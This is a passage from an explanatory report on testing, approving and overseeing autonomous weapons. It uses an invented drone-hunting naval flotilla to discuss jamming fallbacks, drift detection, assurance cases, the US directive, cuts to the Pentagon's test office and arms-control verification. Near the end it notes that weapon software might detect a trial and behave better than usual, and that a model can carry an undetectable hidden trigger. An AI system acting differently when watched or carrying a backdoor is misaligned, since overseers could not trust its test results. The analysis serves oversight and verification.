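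Time limits can be too long. In the flotilla's specification, permission to fire lapses after 90 seconds. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 5.4 km in that time, so it could be well out of range when the officer consents and next to the drone when the boat fires. A limit of 15 seconds would reduce that distance to 900 m.

An area limit works only if the boat can determine its position accurately. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, the boat has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows over time. If it grows by half a metre per second, it reaches 300 m after ten minutes. The monitor should add this error to its margin, so that the area in which the boat may fire shrinks until the boat has to hold fire everywhere.

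The officer's power to abort an engagement is a useful backup, but the gun may have fired before the officer uses it, and nobody can call back a shell already in the air. An abort command may also fail if it passes through the faulty software, so the navy should give it a separate circuit that cuts power to the gun. Testers should measure the time from the start of a fault to the last shot, including the time the officer takes to notice.

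### What to do when the link fails

Jamming can cut the boats off from the officer, so the navy has to decide beforehand what the boats will do on their own. An enemy can exploit each choice in a different way.

| What a jammed boat does | Main advantage | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire and stays in place | No shot without consent | Jam the boats, then fly drones past them |
| Holds fire and goes home | The enemy is less likely to capture the boat | Clear the strait without firing |
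| Finishes an engagement the officer has approved | Jamming does not save the drone at the last moment | Send a crewed aircraft close to the drone, knowing that the officer cannot cancel |
| Fires without consent | Jamming does not disarm the boat | Provoke a wrong shot that nobody can stop |

Firing without consent is the worst choice in a crisis. It would give the boats the most independence when nobody could correct them, and ordinary radio interference could have the same effect as an attack. The flotilla could instead hold fire, stop following contacts and withdraw slowly to the middle of its box while a crewed ship takes over. Some drones would get through, and if the navy can't accept that, it should keep the crewed ship close enough to deal with them.

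### How test evidence goes out of date

Fixed limits stay in force when the enemy or the software changes, but test results may no longer apply. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to new jammers by changing radio frequencies, and later by using drones that receive commands through fibre-optic cable or use onboard software to find their way to a target. Such changes have often taken weeks or months, so trials as long as the flotilla's ten-month helicopter trials would be too slow to keep up with them.

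A system that keeps learning in service might adapt to changing conditions, as a spam filter does when spammers change their methods. Kwik (2025) makes this comparison in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, but warns that such learning also makes behaviour harder to predict. Some lawyers fear that a weapon that keeps learning would invalidate its legal review as soon as anyone used it. Kwik thinks people often overstate this concern, because changing a few of a model's parameters does not fundamentally alter its behaviour, but he considers the underlying concern valid.

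Stored memory can change how a system behaves even if nobody updates the software. Richard and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains a picture of sea traffic from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensor data, without marking which is which. If the agent guesses that a vessel is a fishing boat, the next officer may take this as fact. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

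Clearing the agent's memory after every watch would restore the system the testers approved, but it would also remove the information that makes the agent useful. The navy could instead record the source and time of each item and let inferences expire after twelve hours. Correcting errors is harder, because a wrong entry may survive in summaries or in other agents' copies after someone has fixed the original.

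### Detecting drift and testing updates

Drift detection means comparing a system's current inputs or behaviour with a baseline. Suppose that in trials the boats' model labelled 2% of objects "unknown". In a week with 1,000 objects, the navy would expect about 20 unknowns and might investigate if there were 34 or more. Chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1 week in 100. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the weekly count would reach 34 about 85% of the time.

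Rare errors are much harder to notice. If five helicopters pass each week and the model starts to misidentify 1 in 100 of them, the first mistake will come after about 20 weeks on average. The check also misses confident errors. If the enemy paints its drones white and the model labels them all "gull", the number of unknowns may not rise.

Testers of AI agents need to track sequences of actions, such as which tools an agent uses and in what order. Richard and colleagues suggest first running the agent repeatedly on the same task to see how much its actions normally vary. They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of the inputs that the agent in service receives. If the two versions give different answers, stored memory may have changed the agent in service. But if the enemy's new tactics cause the same errors in both versions, the comparison will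 show no difference.

When the navy reruns its old tests after an update (regression testing), the total score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model labels 9,800 of 10,000 stored images correctly and a retrained one labels 9,840 correctly. The new model may have corrected 100 errors and made 60 new ones. If many of the 60 are images of helicopters, the update has made the boats more dangerous. For AI agents, testers have to compare the range of results before and after an update.

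A staged release limits the harm from faults that these tests miss. The navy could first run the new model on one boat without letting it control anything, then give it control of that boat, then of three. If a fault disables a boat on 5% of patrols, 20 patrols by one boat have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 20 patrols by each of three boats have a 95% chance. Boats running the old and new versions have to work together during the release, so that combination also needs testing.

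Evidence can also have an expiry date. In the earlier invented example, a model trained on data up to December was 95% accurate in January and 88% accurate in June. If the navy needs at least 92% accuracy and the decline is steady, the evidence should expire in early March. Some events, such as the first sighting of a new type of drone, should make the evidence expire sooner. Richard and colleagues add that someone must be responsible for acting when evidence expires.

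### Kwik's iterative assessment

Expiry dates and retests after updates do not cover a fault that was present from the start. Kwik imagines drones that kill civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, causes an error in their software. Neither the drones nor the region has changed since the tests, so a rule requiring a new review after a change would not apply. Freezing the model would not help either. But people now know about the fault, or could know if they compared reports.

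Kwik proposes treating every legal review as provisional and revising it as reports come in from the field. Units also have to share reports with each other and with their superiors. Suppose eight platoons each use a weapon in 50 engagements, and the weapon attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 trials. A platoon that sees one mistake may attribute it to bad luck, since at that error rate a platoon has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. But if three of the eight platoons each report a mistake, the chance of at least that many seeing one at the same error rate is below 1%.

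Commanders then have to act before engineers find the cause. In Kwik's example, they could stop using the drones, use them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby, or keep them for defence in areas without local civilians. He would not accept merely checking for distinctive clothing, because commanders would know from the reports only that something about the local population was causing the errors, and would be guessing that it was the clothing.

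Kwik acknowledges that this takes time, staff and communications that armed forces often lack. He cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found American assessments after attacks were often slow and incomplete. Such assessments mostly cover whether the attack achieved its military aim and rarely cover harm to civilians.

His method is meant to stop accidents from recurring, and he accepts that it may not prevent the first one. That limits its value against escalation, because the first wrong shot in the strait could start a clash. The navy should therefore also learn from near misses. Whenever the officer refuses a request to fire on a helicopter, the boats should save the sensor data and the navy should investigate as if the boats had fired.

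### When earlier evidence can be reused

Retesting everything after every change is impossible at wartime speed. If the navy updates the boats weekly and each time wants to show from scratch that they make fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000 approaches, it needs 2,995 clean trials for each update, or

52 × 2,995 = 155,740

a year. That is about 427 flights a day. At ten a day, one year's updates would take more than 42 years to test. Even 300 new flights for each update, enough to support a failure rate below 1%, would mean 43 flights a day.

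Some evidence can remain valid after a change, depending on what has changed. Deciding which evidence remains valid is a technical judgement, separate from the policy question of whether an earlier approval still applies.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New layout on the officer's screen | Results for recognition and steering | How quickly and accurately officers decide |
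| Retrained recognition model | Proof that the monitor keeps boats inside the box | Recognition in each important condition, the monitor's miss rate, officers' supervision |
| Enemy repaints its drones | Results for steering, stopping and radio links | Recognition of drones and of aircraft that now resemble them |

The second row shows a limit to the advantage that Hobbs and colleagues describe. A proof that the monitor will stop a boat in time holds for any recognition model, but the share of recognition errors that the monitor catches is a measured figure that depends on which errors the model makes. If the old model failed mostly in fog and the new one fails in low sun, a monitor that worked well in fog may now miss most failures.

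Recordings can replace some flights. If the navy saved the sensor data from its original 2,995 approaches, it could run the new model on all of them within hours. A clean result is good evidence about recognition, as long as the developers have never trained on the recordings or used them to choose between versions. It is much weaker evidence about steering, because a boat that took a different course would have recorded different pictures. The recordings also contain no drones or tactics that the enemy has introduced since.

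Another way to save work, which Richard and colleagues mention, is for the authorities to approve a limited range of changes in advance. For instance, the navy could test the boats with the confidence threshold for a second look set at 75% and again at 85%, then let engineers choose any value in between.

The navy can deploy an urgent update before the retests are complete if it restricts what the updated boats may do. Boats with a new recognition model could track and report drones immediately, while crewed ships did any shooting. The navy would restore the boats' permission to fire once the new model had passed its tests.

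## Who approves a system, and the dispute over testing and speed

An official has to decide when the boats have passed enough tests to be allowed to open fire, by weighing together the results from stored images, simulators, helicopter flights and planted errors.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to claims about how a system will behave in use. Engineers start with a main claim, which in this example is that the invented flotilla is very unlikely to fire on a crewed aircraft. They divide it into smaller claims that tests can support, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. A good case also lists reasons to doubt each claim.

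| Claim | Invented evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks to fire on a crewed helicopter in no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches | 2,995 approaches without a mistake | A rival may fly in light that the trials hardly covered |
| Officers miss no more than 5% of wrong requests | 59 planted errors caught in a row | Glare may spoil the officer's picture too |
| The gun cannot fire outside the patrol box | A proof about the monitor, and bench tests | Jamming may give the boat a false position |
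| The boats carry the model that passed the tests | A matching digital fingerprint | The coordinating software may have changed |

The argument that joins the first two claims is a multiplication. If both rates are exactly at their limits, the boats fire wrongly in

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

of approaches, or 1 in 20,000. Twelve boats that each meet 200 helicopters then have about an 11% chance of at least one wrong shot. But the officers' 5% must apply to the errors that the model really makes. If most of those occur in low sun, where officers miss half, the chance is about 70%. Both test results could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, so reviewers need to examine the argument as closely as the evidence.

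Engineers can calculate the 11%, but whoever has authority to accept the risk must decide whether it is acceptable. That decision depends on what the boats protect and what a wrong shot might start.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A navy can guard against this by asking people who didn't help build the boats to try to refute the case.

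### Who signs under the American directive

Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, certain weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

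In the first review, the officials examine the design and plans to verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the programme has a plan for realistic tests. In the second, they look at results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The programme also needs a completed legal review and a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the use of the weapon that could cause failures. The early review is useful because changing the design is still cheap.

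Many weapons do not need either review. The table applies the exemptions to different versions of the flotilla.

| How the boats work | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| The officer selects each drone before a boat fires | No, the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| The boats choose and fire at drones in a sudden or massed attack on a crewed ship, and the officer can stop them | No |
| The boats choose and fire at equipment that threatens the boats themselves, and the officer can stop them | No |
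| The boats only jam drones | No, the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| The boats hunt drones across the whole patrol box and fire without consent | Yes |
| The boats keep choosing targets after jamming has cut off the officer | Yes |

The third row matters most for escalation. Two uncrewed flotillas returning each other's fire are the central case in the flash war argument, yet the United States could probably deploy such boats without senior review, as long as an operator could intervene. One reason for the exemption is that defensive weapons often have only seconds to react. Another is that it covers only materiel targets. But whether it applies depends on what the weapon defends and whom it could hit, not on how an opponent's software might respond. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing standards, and acquisition rules must require programmes to document why an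 exemption applies.

The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. A decision-support tool that recommends strikes therefore needs no approval under the directive unless it is part of a weapon. An unarmed boat that shadows a foreign warship also needs none, even though the warship's captain may not know it is unarmed.

The second approval is required for operational use but not for tests, exercises or experiments. A flotilla could therefore exercise beside the disputed strait before anyone had approved it for fielding, and the rival might not distinguish the exercise from a patrol. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

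A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. Someone has to judge what counts as "substantially". For a retrained recognition model, that judgement requires tests comparing the old and new versions, because nobody can otherwise tell how much the behaviour has changed.

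The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Department published it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the responsible official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Officials have since described it as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it provides a way to approve such weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update.

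### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Department had not publicly reissued the directive by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

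The memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for this work. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

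Two details could help testers. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule mainly protects against suppliers who might withdraw or restrict their products, but it also makes it easier to keep the tested version in service. The White House also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is more demanding than a test within those conditions. For the flotilla, it would mean checking what the boats do in fog, as well as whether they detect it.

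A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The KataGo attacks show that such manipulation can work against a very capable program. Gallego asked whether the Department had assessed this danger but gave no evidence that an adversary had tried such manipulation.

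Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The bill would also create a repository for records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered all the services, every unit with the same model could learn from a record of one unit's refused request to fire on a helicopter. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* indicates that negotiators were still working on a final text in November.

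### Cuts to the independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the Pentagon's operational tests and is independent of the programmes that buy weapons. For autonomous weapons under the office's oversight, the director evaluates whether tests were rigorous and realistic. The director also sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery (Air Force Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*). In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers who opposed the cuts complained that the Department had still given Congress no analysis to justify them.

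A June 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made the effects clearer. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes under its oversight from 265 to 173, leaving nearly six programmes for each civilian post, up from about two. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that some remaining staff now cover types of warfare in which they lack expertise.

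The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but they did not report a case where the cuts had led to a faulty weapon reaching troops. Such a case would be hard to find because the staff who might have documented the fault have left. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster purchasing route. New autonomous weapons may well be developed under either type of programme.

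The office has removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern has some merit, because an enemy who knew that the boats fail in low sun could attack at dawn. However, many of the reports had been public for years, so rivals could already have copied them. Withholding new reports would protect more information, but it would also leave voters and most researchers unable to check whether anyone has corrected the faults.

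### Reusing test results against drones

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of weapons and equipment that stop drones. The invented flotilla is also meant to stop drones, but the devices the memorandum covers are much simpler. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the memorandum's main principles. If one service or agency has cleared a component, a use or a test result, others facing the same threat must use that work to speed up their own decisions. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

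*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official announcement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone systems.

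Much of this is sensible. A second base has no reason to retest whether a gun mount can bear the recoil. But it may need to retest recognition, because the same model in the same configuration may fail against a new background. If the first base is in a desert and the second is beside a flying club, the second needs new tests with light aircraft. The rule allows these tests if officials treat defending a base beside a flying club as a different use, but not if they define the use simply as "base defence".

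A corrected copy dated 5 November kept the same approach. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Delay carries risk, and officials who never have to account for it may delay too readily. But the rule also gives them a new reason to approve, because a refusal attracts attention at once, while a fault they miss may not appear for years. A matching record of approvals that later led to harm or near misses would balance these incentives.

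### Project Agincourt and selection by performance

The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons put even more weight on performance in use. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk reports that its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Department buys in large numbers and which it drops. They also want combatant commanders to choose their own mix of systems. The project should produce a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's initial capability, but the flotilla's helicopter trials alone would take up most of that year.

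Competitions let officers compare products side by side, and a supplier can't hide a poor system behind a good presentation. But they measure common successes much better than rare failures. In an invented example, two suppliers compete for the flotilla. System A stops 95% of drones but requests permission to fire on 1 helicopter in 500. System B stops 90% of drones and requests permission to fire on 1 helicopter in 5,000. In a competition with 100 drones and 20 helicopters, A would usually stop more drones, and it would have a 96% chance of making no mistake with a helicopter. The judges would probably choose A without seeing any evidence that it is ten times as likely as B to request a wrong shot.

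Combat provides more encounters, and against a real enemy. But most alarms in open war are real, while more than nine in ten are false in a tense peace, under the invented figures used earlier. A model that has performed well in combat may therefore never have faced peacetime traffic, where a wrong shot could start a war. Crews also notice a missed drone sooner than a harmless misidentification, so commanders who select systems by their combat record need someone to count harmless misidentifications too.

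### British and Chinese practice

The British Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout defence, including tools that only advise a commander, which the American directive would not cover. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and pass the most serious upwards, to ministers if necessary.

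The American system specifies in advance which weapons three named officials must review, while in the British system the seniority of the decision-maker depends on the assessed risk. The British approach is better suited to a system whose danger comes from its setting, such as an unarmed boat beside a foreign warship, but it depends more on the first assessment. A project team that overlooks the risk of escalation may rate the boat as low-risk and never refer the decision to a more senior official. In the American system, a programme cannot avoid review of a plainly autonomous weapon by rating its risk as low.

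China has published principles for military AI but no comparable procedure for testing and approving a weapon. In papers for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it has proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, defined as those that have all of five features. Two of these are that a person cannot stop the system and that it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The definition is so narrow that a navy could comply with the ban and still deploy almost any weapon it wanted, including the flotilla. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed journal articles by Chinese defence researchers and found open concern about the quality of military data and the trustworthiness of AI. The articles are evidence that Chinese experts know about these problems, but not of what Chinese testers do about them.

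### The case for fielding quickly

Supporters of speed argue that if drones are already attacking ships, every month of trials leaves crews without a defence. In their view, a ten-month trial gives precise results about tactics the enemy no longer uses, and a small force learns more by using the weapon, reporting faults and receiving corrections every week. Scanlon reports that Hegseth has argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in battle. The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming rests partly on the same reasoning.

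Learning in use works only if the first mistakes do little harm and someone records them. If officers refuse 95% of the boats' wrong requests to fire, the first wrong request has a 95% chance of being a warning instead of a shot. If the boats fire without consent, the first error is an unintended engagement. A force that wants to learn quickly therefore has more need of supervision and good records at the start. It also needs independent analysts to compare reports from different units. The cuts have weakened the test office, which sets the standards for that data.

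### The case for independent tests first

People who want independent tests to come first point out that a supplier wants to sell and a programme manager wants to deliver on time. Either can skew the results without lying, by choosing convenient targets or by no longer looking for faults once the results look good. Military Times recounts that Congress gave the test office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. Independence matters more for a learned system, because outsiders cannot find its faults by reading a design. Early tests also protect a weapon's reputation with the crews who use it.

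The usual objection to independent testing is that it takes too long, but testing need not wait until the end of a programme. In a separate report on faster acquisition, GAO recommended that testers help plan a programme from the start, test in repeated rounds and take regular advice from users. The Department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. A more serious weakness in the case for independent testing is that officials may ignore the results, as the Army did with Patriot. When they do, the test protects nobody if the tester cannot delay the weapon.

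### The case for prohibition

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all others. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wants a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people.

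The argument for a prohibition begins with the law. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not launch attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. They can't judge that harm if they don't know what will trigger a weapon. More tests may not help against an enemy who looks for the conditions that testers missed. Officials who want a weapon badly enough may also find a way to approve it if the process requires only "sufficient" confidence. A prohibition leaves less room for such pressure and applies before the first accident.

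It is hard to decide how predictable a weapon must be. If the flotilla sends a request to fire on 1 helicopter in 1,000, its users can predict its error rate but not which helicopter it will target. Whether that is predictable enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is much like the question the approving official faces. Predictable weapons can also be dangerous, and a ban on unpredictable ones would not have covered Patriot's overly broad rules. The Red Cross's limits on area and duration avoid part of the difficulty because they reduce the harm from both predictable and unpredictable faults. Neither organisation's main prohibition would stop a person from acting on a decision-support tool's bad advice.

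### The facts on which they disagree

Some of the dispute is about values. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross would object to a machine that selects people as targets even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Much of the rest is about measurable facts.

An invented calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose that enemy drones kill one sailor every two months on average while the navy waits for the boats. A ten-month trial then costs five lives. If a clash caused by an undetected fault would kill 100 people, the trial saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of such a clash by more than

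5 / 100 = 5 percentage points.

A one-month trial leads to half a death on average, so it needs to lower the chance of a clash by only half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If the clash might become a war that kills 10,000 people, even the ten-month trial is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by 0.05 percentage points. In a tense peace, when the drones watch but do not attack, waiting causes no deaths.

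People who favour speed tend to have an ongoing war in mind, while people who favour testing tend to think of a first incident between states at peace, and each may be right about their own case. They also disagree about how much a trial lowers the risk, which depends on how many serious faults testers find that crews would not have reported within weeks, before they caused harm. A navy could count these if it recorded both the faults testers find and the faults crews report. It is also unclear how soon test results go out of date. A ten-month trial is still useful if accuracy falls by a percentage point a month, but if the enemy can halve accuracy in a week, the trial is useful mainly for the parts of the system that the enemy cannot affect, such as the monitor.

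Advocates of prohibition mainly doubt that anyone can keep a weapon that uses machine learning within the conditions for which its testers predicted its effects. Trials could settle this for a particular weapon by measuring how often it acts outside those conditions without detecting that it has left them. The flotilla might pass, since it has a fixed area, a short list of targets and an officer's consent, but a swarm free to search a city for days would have a much weaker case.

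### Agreements between states

All three positions concern what one state does with its own weapons. The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it pledge to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding, and nobody checks compliance. It is mainly useful as a list of precautions for armed forces new to the subject and as a common vocabulary for allies.

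States are discussing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The member states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many states favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. But the convention works by consensus, so any one military power can block a treaty or insist on weaker terms. Willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties changed the practice of many armed forces, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

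On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for incidents involving AI and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Such a channel addresses the fourth link in the chain from a fault to escalation, where the opponent mistakes an accident for an attack. In the invented strait, it would have to connect people who know what the boats have just done, within minutes. A line between foreign ministries that takes a day to get an answer might prevent a second clash but not the reply to the first shot. The navy that made the mistake must also be able to find out what happened, so its boats need to record why they fired.

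In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies undertook not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions and to meet regularly to discuss complaints. It did not limit weapons or require either side to reveal secrets. Each navy followed it because both wanted to avoid a collision that could turn into a battle.

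In the strait, a similar agreement might keep uncrewed boats 3 km from crewed ships, require a particular light when software is steering, and forbid aiming a gun during an approach. Such rules also lower the loop gain, because each side's software receives fewer signals that look like an attack. They are harder for an uncrewed boat to follow than for a captain, who can apply them sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. The boat can keep its distance from a crewed ship only if its model recognises the ship as crewed. Engineers on both sides would have to turn the agreement into requirements and test whether the boats meet them.

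### Why a rival's tests are so hard to check

During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space, but software cannot be counted this way. Two boats with the same hull may run different models, one that behaves cautiously and one that behaves recklessly, and a navy can replace one with the other in minutes. Even if a rival invited inspectors to a trial, the result would apply only to the software version and conditions the rival had chosen, and the software might detect the trial and behave better than usual.

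Inspectors would learn more from the model and its training data, but few states would hand them over, since a rival could practise against a copy. The Pentagon has stopped publishing even summaries of its tests for fear of revealing weaknesses, so it is unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the details. Even full access might not reveal a hidden trigger, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some models.

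States could describe their approval procedures, name the official who must sign, or agree on definitions without disclosing how a particular weapon performed. Each side could then judge whether the other has a serious approval process, but not whether the other follows it. A digital fingerprint could show that a boat still carries the software version its owner declared, but only if inspectors could read the boat's computer and trust the reading.

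Behaviour at sea is easier to check, because both sides can observe it. Each navy can log how close the other's boats come, how fast they approach and what signals they give, and bring the log to the next meeting. A year without a breach would be fair evidence that the rival's peacetime software keeps to the agreed distance, but not that its wartime software would.
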